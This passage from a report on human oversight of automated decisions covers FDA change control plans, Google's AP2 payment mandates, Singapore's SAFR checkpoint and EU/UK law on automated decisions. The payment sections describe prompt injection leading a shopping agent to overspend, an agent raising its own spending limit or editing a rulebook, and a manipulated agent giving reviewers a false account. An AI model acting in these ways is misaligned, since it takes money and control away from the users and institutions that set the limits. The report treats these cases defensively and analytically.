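Few companies have used the American option so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues identified 794 AI products that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026). Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch (*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026).

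*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 products (16.7%) had plans. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because if the 168 products were all among the 794, the other 626 would have had only 15 plans. The studies may have selected products or identified plans differently, but in both, most products had no plan.

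Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. One barrier may be that a company has to predict its updates and design tests for them while it is still seeking authorisation for the product. If FDA and the company can't resolve problems with a plan, FDA can authorise the product without it, so a company in a hurry may leave the plan out.

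Published information about the plans is incomplete. In Dabek and colleagues' study, 90% of plans had a public list of modifications, 83% a protocol and 72% an impact assessment. Where companies described how they would notify users, 70% relied on labelling or instructions and 33% on a notice in the software, with some using both. A radiologist who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss an update, and might keep trusting or doubting the software based on an older version's mistakes.

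More than half of the 28 plans from 2024 were for radiology products. One company has used its plan for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the plan, which allowed the company to retrain the model if the new version met the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The company also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

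### When small changes add up

A product can become much worse even if every update passes its test. Suppose a plan lets each version lose up to two percentage points of sensitivity compared with the one before. If six updates in a row each lose 1.5 points, all six pass, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. If each version also had to stay within two points of the original, the second update would fail because it would be three points below. FDA recommends both comparisons, partly for this reason, and Fibresolve's fixed targets serve a similar purpose.

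Average performance can also hide a problem. After several updates, the mammogram software might work with eight makes of machine and four levels of breast density. That makes 32 combinations, so a test set of 400 cancers would average only 12 or 13 per combination. The software could do badly on dense breasts with one make of machine without changing the overall result much. FDA asks companies to test high-risk subgroups and assess how changes interact, but a company can't do this well without enough data.

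Repeated testing can also let a weak update through. If a version that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries ten such versions has up to about a 40% chance of getting one through. FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it. Recording failures also helps, because one pass after nine failures is much less convincing than a pass on the first attempt.

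Congress added a safeguard against changes accumulating across different companies' products. Under the U.S. Code, a company may use only the version from before the planned changes as a predicate (the product to which it compares its own) until FDA has cleared the updated version in a later submission. Otherwise, a rival could show that its product was equivalent to an updated version that FDA had never examined, and another company could then compare its product with the rival's.

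That later submission is also when FDA learns how the updates have changed the product as a whole. The company has to summarise the changes it has made, though FDA doesn't intend to review again whether each was adequate. The guidance sets no expiry date for a plan, so a company that follows its plan could go a long time without making such a submission. A plan could require a new review after a set number of updates, which would limit how far the product could change before FDA reviewed it again.

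In the meantime, much depends on monitoring. According to *AEGIS*, FDA's adverse event database is poorly suited to this because companies don't have to report a gradual loss of accuracy. If a company has a plan, FDA expects it to monitor its products, and in September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure AI products' performance in real use. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has also told FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance after release. Some think its existing powers are enough, and FDA has even considered exempting several types of AI radiology products from 510(k) review.

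## Payment agents: spending under a signed mandate

A shopper can approve a purchase in advance and leave an AI agent to make it, just as the FDA can approve some software updates in advance. The agent searches online shops, fills a basket and pays when it finds something that meets the shopper's conditions, even if the shopper is asleep.

Online payment systems assume that a person is looking at a trusted page and pressing "buy". PayPal notes that authentication, authorisation and accountability all depend on that person being there. When the request comes from an agent, the seller can't tell whether the shopper asked for two tickets or the agent misunderstood. If the shopper later disputes the charge, it isn't clear whether the shopper, the agent's developer, the seller or the bank should bear the loss.

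In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for proving what the shopper authorised. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets secure sign-in standards.

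### Two mandates and who signs them

In the protocol, a mandate is a digital document signed so that any later alteration can be detected. This meaning is narrower than the one used so far, because it covers only a purchase and its payment, not everything the shopper has told the agent to do.

The launch version had separate mandates for the shopper's intent, the basket and the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the current version, which has two. The *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and goes to the seller. The *payment mandate* covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. It goes to the bank or digital wallet that holds the card details, and to the companies that process the payment. UCP, a companion standard for online shopping, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting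 the funds.

A mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises a specific basket at a specific price, while an open mandate sets conditions that a later basket must meet.

| | Shopper present | Shopper absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the shopper approves | The final basket and payment | Conditions for a future purchase |
| Who signs the open mandates | Nobody, as there are none | The shopper |
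| Who signs the closed mandates | The shopper | The agent |

The shopper signs on a *trusted surface*, such as a wallet app on a phone. The surface displays the terms, confirms the shopper's identity (for example, with a fingerprint) and adds the signature. In one variant, the agent's provider signs after the shopper consents, and must keep its signing key where the agent can't use it. The trusted surface and the checks that sellers and banks carry out must all run on predictable code, without a language model.

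This strictness is a response to *prompt injection*, in which text on a web page or in a message gets an agent to do something its user didn't ask for. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers can't currently prevent prompt injection, and tells them to treat every agent as a potential attacker.

An open checkout mandate can list acceptable shops and products. In one of the documentation's examples, the agent may buy one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one specific pair of socks. It can choose the colour, but it can't buy both pairs of shoes or leave out the socks. An open payment mandate can set a maximum price and a range of payment dates. It can also allow repeat purchases, such as one a month for a year within a total budget.

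AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. In its sample purchase, the shopper authorises the agent to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop for up to $200. The mandates last an hour, and the agent pays $199.

### Buying concert tickets

Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy two standing tickets for a concert on Friday 20 November if the total, including fees, is $300 or less. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for two Friday standing tickets from either of two sellers, and an open payment mandate for up to $300 on her card. Both expire in three days. Her phone displays the terms, she approves them with her fingerprint, and the phone signs both mandates. The mandates identify the agent's signing key, so anyone who copied them would need that key to use them.

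The next day, one seller has two Friday tickets for $280. The purchase then goes through these steps:

1. The seller sends the agent a signed description of the basket.
2. The agent fills in closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key.
3. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the woman's bank, which checks the amount, the payee, the card and the expiry time. The bank then issues a payment code for this purchase only.
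4. The agent sends the code and both checkout mandates to the seller, which checks the tickets against the woman's conditions and takes the payment.
5. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The woman doesn't need to do anything. The table shows what happens if the agent finds something else.

| What the agent finds | May it buy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two Friday tickets for $280 | Yes | They meet every condition |
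| Two Friday tickets for $320 | No | The price is $20 over the limit |
| Two Friday tickets for $290, plus a $24 fee | No | The total is $314 |
| Two Saturday tickets for $240 | No | She authorised Friday only |
| Two Friday tickets for $280, on the fourth day | No | The mandates have expired |

In each of the last four cases, the agent can ask the woman to sign new mandates. If it tries to buy without asking, the bank should refuse the $320 purchase, because the price limit is in the payment mandate. The seller should refuse the Saturday purchase, because the bank sees the amount and the payee but not which night the tickets are for. A dishonest seller could ignore the condition and take the money. The woman's signed mandate would then be evidence in a dispute, though the protocol leaves it to payment networks to decide who bears the loss.

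To exclude Saturday's concert, the agent has to list the product code for Friday's tickets in the mandate, because the protocol's built-in date limit applies to the day of payment, not the day of the concert. This works only if the seller gives each night its own code.

The protocol also has a weak point when both sellers offer a suitable pair at $280. AP2 forbids an agent from submitting a second purchase under the same mandate unless the first was rejected. Banks and payment processors may refuse overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. If a faulty agent submits both purchases and none of them refuses, the woman could end up with four tickets and a bill for $560.

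### Instructions that need interpreting

In a vaguer ticket example from the documentation, the user wants two seats "close to the main stage" as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. A bank's software can check the price limit, but no simple rule can check "close", so the agent has to turn the phrase into something a seller can verify, such as a list of seating blocks.

AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user to confirm it before leaving, while mistakes are still easy to correct. For example, if the agent has chosen blocks A to F and the user thinks E and F are too far away, the user can remove them. In the coding cases where Anthropic's classifier misread what a user had authorised, nobody had first checked its interpretation with the user.

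The user may still approve the wrong list, because the letters that label seating blocks mean little without a seating plan, and some people will approve without reading, as some developers do with coding agents. The protocol is a specification, so it includes no data on how often people notice errors in the mandates they read.

If the agent misinterprets the user's request and the user signs the resulting mandate, the agent is authorized to act on the mistake. The seller and the bank receive the signed conditions but not the original conversation, which the protocol keeps private. They can stop the agent from buying seats outside the signed list, but they can't tell if the list is wrong.

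An agent may also be unable to write the list, for example because tickets that aren't yet on sale may have no product codes. Developers can define new types of condition, such as an area of the venue, but software that doesn't recognise a condition has to treat it as unmet. When the seller or the bank can't tell whether a purchase meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact basket. Tickets for a popular concert may be gone by the time the user responds to this escalation.

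The spending limits in an AP2 mandate can be ambiguous. AP2 defines the maximum price in cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. Its description of the total budget doesn't specify a unit. A limit of 30,000 would be $300 in cents or $30,000 in dollars, so two companies could enforce very different limits under the same mandate.

### Why an agent shouldn't extend its own authority

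Suppose the cheapest Friday tickets cost $320, and the agent knows that the woman paid $400 to see the same band last year. The agent may be right that she would accept $320, but it shouldn't approve the extra $20 itself, because the limit is there to protect her when the agent is wrong.

If the agent has misread the price or her wishes, it will probably repeat the mistake when it considers whether to raise the limit. An agent that approves its own request is like two reviewers who make all the same errors. Hidden text on a web page that gets the agent to overspend could also get it to raise the limit first. With a limit it can't change, a manipulated agent can waste at most $300 on a single purchase. In the escalation inequality, the signed limit caps the error cost W, and letting the agent raise the limit would remove that cap.

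Small extensions also add up. An agent that raises a $300 limit by 10% five times can spend $483. The seller and the bank also want proof of what the woman agreed to, which an extension signed by the agent would not provide.

The protocol prevents self-approval by keeping the two signatures separate. The agent can sign a closed mandate, but that signature is valid only within the conditions of an open mandate, which the agent cannot sign. A second agent shouldn't approve the extra $20 either, unless the woman has given it that authority. She could, for instance, authorize spending up to $330 in advance if fewer than 20 tickets remain.

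OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, applies a similar principle to agents in general. The September 2025 version requires an agent to have an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop to ask. The agent must pause and get confirmation before exceeding that scope. Every scope must also include a time or condition at which the agent stops until somebody approves more work.

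The scope described in the Model Spec covers more than a payment mandate does. To buy the tickets, an agent might create an account with the seller or agree to marketing emails, and a limit on items and price would not prevent either. But the Model Spec relies on the model to stop before it exceeds its scope. The seller and the bank enforce a payment mandate, and their software can decline a purchase even if the agent treats it as permitted.

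### The cost of asking about every variation

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the $320 tickets are worth $360 to the woman and a 10% chance that they are worth only $300. Suppose also that asking her takes a dollar's worth of her time, and that one time in four the tickets sell out before she answers.

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Don't buy | $0 |
| Buy without asking | +$34 |
| Ask first | +$26 |

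On these figures, asking costs her $8 on average. But the 90% is the agent's own estimate, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that language models often overestimate how likely they are to be right about a person's choice. If the true chance is 50%, buying without asking is worth $10 and asking is worth $14. Asking is better whenever the true chance is below about 63%.

The woman can judge better than the agent how she would feel about paying $320, and she can do so when she signs the mandate. If she wouldn't mind the extra $20, she can set the limit at $320, and the agent won't have to guess.

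This matters more for frequent purchases. Suppose an agent orders 40 grocery items a week and 10% are out of stock. If it asks about every substitute, the shopper gets about 200 questions a year and will probably start approving them without reading. A mandate that lists two acceptable brands for each item and limits the total would avoid most of these questions. Albu, writing for the payments news site The Paypers, makes a similar point about money laundering investigations, where too much human review cancels out the time an agent saves.

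A wider mandate also increases how much the user can lose. If the woman sets a limit of $500 instead of $300 for tickets that normally cost $280, a manipulated agent can waste another $200. AP2 recommends notifying users even when an agent acts alone, so they can spot a bad purchase, but this helps little if the seller doesn't refund tickets.

### Singapore's checkpoint for financial agents

Banks have to make the same trade-off across far more transactions. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), developed with financial companies. Fintech News Singapore reports that it covers agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit. SAFR isn't binding, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes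 agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) emphasises that the framework is not regulatory guidance and doesn't indicate what future guidance will require.

SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes how it works. The agent submits a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The system first confirms the agent's identity against a register. It then checks the action against a rulebook that the institution maintains, which can include company policies, legal requirements and customer mandates. Finally, it denies the action, escalates it to a person, lets it run automatically or marks it for observation. The system records every decision in a tamper-evident log.

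A bank that escalated everything would lose most of the benefit of using an agent. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists five factors that determine the outcome: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could hurt the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. His article promotes his company's monitoring software, but the list is useful for comparing triggers. Of the three triggers in this report, it includes only irreversibility. The rulebook covers the mandate, and a bank could treat disagreement between reviewers as a sign that a case is unusual.

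These factors can catch a problem that a simple limit would miss. Suppose a company lets its agent pay supplier invoices of up to $10,000. An $8,000 invoice arrives from a familiar supplier but lists a new bank account, a common sign of fraud. The payment is within the limit, but the checkpoint could escalate it because the account is new and a bank transfer is hard to reverse.

The person who receives an escalation needs reliable evidence, but the agent writes the record that comes with the escalation. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper acknowledges that a manipulated agent could submit a false but internally consistent account. A reviewer who saw only that account would be much like the officer in Davidovic's argument, who approves a strike on evidence that an agent selected. Boksic, whose company sells independent records of what agents do, recommends comparing the agent's account with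 such a record. The advice is sound whoever supplies the record.

The paper also criticises many institutions' current practice of escalating cases by email or dashboard flag, with no deadline and no record for auditors. An agent waiting for approval then cannot determine whether anyone will respond.

Neither law firm describes a rule on whether a mandate may change while an agent is running. The design seems to allow it, because the institution can edit its rulebook and the system checks each action just before execution. If a customer lowered a limit, the system could apply the new limit to the next payment without restarting the agent. The log has to record the mandate used for each check, so an investigator could see which limit applied.

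A lower limit is harder to enforce under Google's protocol. Editing a signed mandate invalidates the signature, so the shopper has to sign a new one, and the old one stays valid until it expires. AP2 says the agent's software should let users manage their active mandates, but leaves further controls outside the agent for later work. If the woman lowers her limit from $300 to $200, she may be relying on the agent's software to stop using the old mandate.

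The greater risk with SAFR is that the wrong party raises a limit. If an agent could edit the rulebook, it could raise its own limit, and every later payment would pass the checkpoint and be logged as authorised. The institution therefore has to keep the agent from editing the rulebook and send any request for a higher limit to the customer or to an employee with authority over the mandate.

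## European law: when a person must be involved

European law can require a lender to involve a person in a loan decision, even though the lender otherwise chooses how much of the work to leave to software. The applicant has no control over that choice, unlike a shopper who signs a payment mandate and decides when the agent has to come back and ask. The law mostly requires a person because of how much a decision affects somebody, which isn't quite the same as reviewer disagreement, an irreversible action or a change to the system's mandate.

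### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation doesn't define that degree, but its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement. A film recommendation wouldn't normally affect someone enough to qualify.

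In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU read this right as a general prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. An organisation may leave a significant decision to software only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In each case the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

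Under Article 22, a person must therefore take part before the decision unless an exception applies. If one does, the software can decide alone, and a person gets involved only when somebody asks.

A company shouldn't be able to avoid the prohibition just by having an employee click "approve". Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* explains that a decision is "solely automated" if no person took a meaningful and active part in it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a challenge by four Uber drivers whose accounts the company deactivated after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

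### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* raised a harder question because one company ran the software and another employed the person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells this score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

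The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

The judges thought "decision" in the article was broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that software had produced the score. As for the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer with a low score. The Court of Justice concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

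The judges also worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA could have refused to disclose its method, and the bank couldn't have explained the score because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

After the ruling, SCHUFA could keep producing such scores only under one of the exceptions. A German law on credit scoring might have provided one, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it did, because the law regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies create them.

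The judgment makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having a person sign it. Davidovic similarly argues that an officer's approval of an air strike means little if a machine's selection of evidence explains the result. However, the judges did not say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that they started from the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders' usual practice. A score that a bank treats as one factor among several may fall outside the ruling.

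How often loan officers depart from the score when it is wrong is a better test of that question than how often they follow it overall. The overall rate doesn't settle the question, just as a high approval rate didn't prove that coding agents' users were careless.

### What an appeal can correct

When an exception applies, Article 22 lets software act first and a person reverse the result later. This suits a loan refusal better than an irreversible action such as a missile strike, although a successful appeal may come too late if someone else has already bought the house the applicant wanted.

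Suppose a lender's software refuses 2,000 applications, 200 of them wrongly. One in five of the wrongly refused applicants asks for a review, and so does one in ten of the others. Reviewers correct half of the wrong refusals they review, and each review costs €20.

| | Reviews | Errors corrected | Cost per correction | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review on request | 220 | 20 | €220 | 180 |
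| Review every refusal | 2,000 | 100 | €400 | 100 |

Appeals require less review for each correction because the people with the best grounds are more likely to appeal. But they leave most errors uncorrected, and they miss wrongly approved loans entirely, since those applicants have no reason to complain.

People also need to know enough to contest a decision. *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that a company must clearly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough.

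### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The recital on Article 22, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would have clarified that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present, someone refused a loan can argue that automation wasn't "necessary" because the bank has loan officers.

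EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments, which negotiate through the Council, seem to have had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the Council's working text no longer appeared to include the changes to Article 22.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The summaries of that position in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* don't mention Article 22, which suggests but doesn't prove that the governments still want to leave the article unchanged. The European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, according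 to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and the two sides then have to negotiate. Members of the Parliament could still bring the change back. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments they had tabled on the package's privacy rules. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, whether human oversight is required depends on the type of system rather than the individual decision. The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or assessing whether someone qualifies for benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

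Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants and puts a recruiter in charge of overseeing it. The recruiter must be able to understand what the software can and can't do, spot signs that it is malfunctioning, and interpret its rankings correctly. She must be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. She must also be able to disregard or reverse any ranking, decide not to use the software at all, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires the company to choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support her.

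Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the recruiter can be "on the loop", monitoring the software and intervening when needed, without approving each ranking. If the software rejects applicants without her real involvement, Article 22 of the GDPR may still prohibit those rejections. The AI Act also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so an employer could supply the training, the authority and the stop button and still have an overseer who misses nearly every error.

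#### Two people for a biometric match

The Act requires more than one person to confirm a system's result in one case, *remote biometric identification*. This means identifying people, usually at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Unlocking a phone doesn't count, because the phone checks only whether its user is the person they claim to be. The organisation using a remote system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

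Under this rule, the organisation can't act on a match if either of the two people rejects it. That is a sensible default when acting might mean detaining the wrong person. In breast screening, a disagreement between readers goes to arbitration instead.

A second person helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. At that rate, one officer would confirm about 14 of every 100 false matches, while two officers with independent errors would both confirm about two. But a face recognition system tends to produce false matches between people who look alike, which may fool both officers, and in the worst case the second officer would stop none of the 14.

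The rule also increases the number of true matches that are wrongly rejected. If each officer wrongly rejects one true match in ten, two officers working independently will both confirm only 81% of true matches, compared with 90% for a single officer.

EU or national law can also set aside the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This wide exemption could remove the safeguard where it would matter most, because police and border forces are among the most likely users of such systems.

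#### The postponed dates

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (Society for Computers & Law, 2026) reported a deal on a new timeline in May, and the delays have been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as biometrics, education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

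### The UK's version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* sets out. The new articles apply to a *significant decision*, again meaning one with legal or similarly significant effects, if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge whether a person's involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics). The government can issue regulations on what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

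A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to refuse loans automatically. It must tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. For most other significant decisions, the UK has dropped the general prohibition and relies on people to ask for a review afterwards.

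### Why legislators chose significance

| Rule | What brings in a person | When |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, no exception applies | A significant effect | Before the decision |
| GDPR, an exception applies | A request from the person affected | Afterwards |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The type of use | While the system runs |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | A match someone wants to act on | Before acting, with two people |
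| UK rules, most significant decisions | A request from the person affected | Afterwards |

Significance roughly measures the error cost W in the escalation inequality. It covers some reversible decisions, such as a loan refusal, that a trigger based on irreversibility would miss, and it leaves out trivial irreversible actions, such as shredding junk mail. The Robodebt notices would probably have met the test, since a debt notice has legal effects even when the sum is small.

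Whether a decision is significant doesn't depend on p, the chance of error, so Article 22 applies equally to a system that is wrong once in 10,000 cases and to one that is wrong a third of the time. There are good reasons for this, even though it looks inefficient. The company usually holds the only reliable figures on its system's error rate and has an interest in making that rate look low, whereas the person affected and a judge can both see what a decision did. Many people also believe that a machine alone shouldn't settle important matters about them, however accurate it is, and an inequality about expected losses doesn't account for that belief.

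Article 22's test of significant effect works less well for effects that are small individually but large in total. If pricing software overcharges a million customers by €2 each, it may not have affected any of them significantly, although together they have lost €2 million. A review of the pricing rule would be more useful than a million individual appeals. Article 22 doesn't provide for such a review, because it deals with decisions about individuals and not with changes to a system's mandate. The AI Act's rule on substantial modification comes closer.

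### Green's objection

Ben Green thinks laws of this kind can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms that governments use. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and others require that human involvement be meaningful.

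Green argues that all of them assign people a task they mostly can't perform. In the studies he reviews, people struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and they follow wrong advice and override correct advice. He then argues that once a law requires a human overseer, an agency can introduce a badly flawed algorithm and answer critics by pointing to the overseer. The requirement gives the algorithm undeserved legitimacy, and nobody has to show that the agency should be using it at all.

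Before an agency could use an algorithm, he would require it to justify doing so and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

### Elish and the nearest person

Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when something goes wrong with an automated system, its human operator can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She draws on accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts focused on operators' mistakes and gave less attention to the design of the equipment they were struggling with.

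A crash in Arizona in 2018 fits her description well. An Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had failed to watch the road, but also that the software had not recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

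Vasquez did neglect her job, but Uber had given her the kind of work that Bainbridge described in 1983, watching for hours for something that rarely happens. The AI Act partly protects overseers from blame by placing its legal duties on the companies that provide and use a system, not on the overseer personally. It can't prevent an employer from disciplining the person who confirmed a false match.

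### Do overseers correct errors?

Recent experiments support much of Green's argument, but not all of it. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow it as those advised by one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said that they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness and that they wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

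In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found more support for human judgment, using a randomised trial in a Wisconsin court. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw an algorithm's risk assessment in only some cases. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. Green's argument doesn't imply that an agency should remove the person from the decision.

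Overseers also do much better at some tasks than at others. The second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' mammogram experiment caught a far larger share of errors than the testers in Anthropic's study of coding agents did.

### Replies to the critics

The usual reply to Green is that overseers need better training, which the AI Act requires. Training may help people who don't understand a system's limits, but it won't help in every case. White and colleagues found that passport officers were no better than students at matching faces, and that officers with more experience or training were no more accurate than other officers. But some individuals were very accurate, so an agency could gain more by testing candidates and choosing those who do well.

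Employers can also keep testing overseers on the job. At airports, software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of bags to see whether the screeners notice. These tests give a running estimate of each screener's catch rate and make the work less monotonous by giving screeners something to find. A lender could do the same by slipping applications with known errors into a loan officer's queue. Calling for such tests means partly conceding Green's point, because he also wants evidence that oversight works. The tests would turn his objection into a standard that only some systems could meet.

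Even a skilled overseer will tend to agree with the software if they must process 200 cases a day or write a report each time they overrule it. The AI Act requires employers to give overseers authority, but time and protection from reprisals matter just as much in practice. An employer that provides them also has a weaker case for putting all the blame on the overseer, which partly answers Elish's concern.

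Another argument for hearings, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that people seem to value being heard for its own sake. In an experiment reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), some participants could give their views before their work target was set, others only after it was final, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke after the target was final still rated it fairer than those who had no say.

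Green could answer that this is the danger, because a hearing that changes nothing may reconcile people to a wrong decision. Whether he is right depends on what the reviewer hearing the appeal can do. An applicant may know that a debt on her file belongs to someone with the same name, which neither the software nor an overseer could discover from the file. If the reviewer can check what she says and reverse the refusal, the hearing brings in new evidence as well as treating her with respect. It is a hearing in name only if the reviewer can do no more than read the score back to her.
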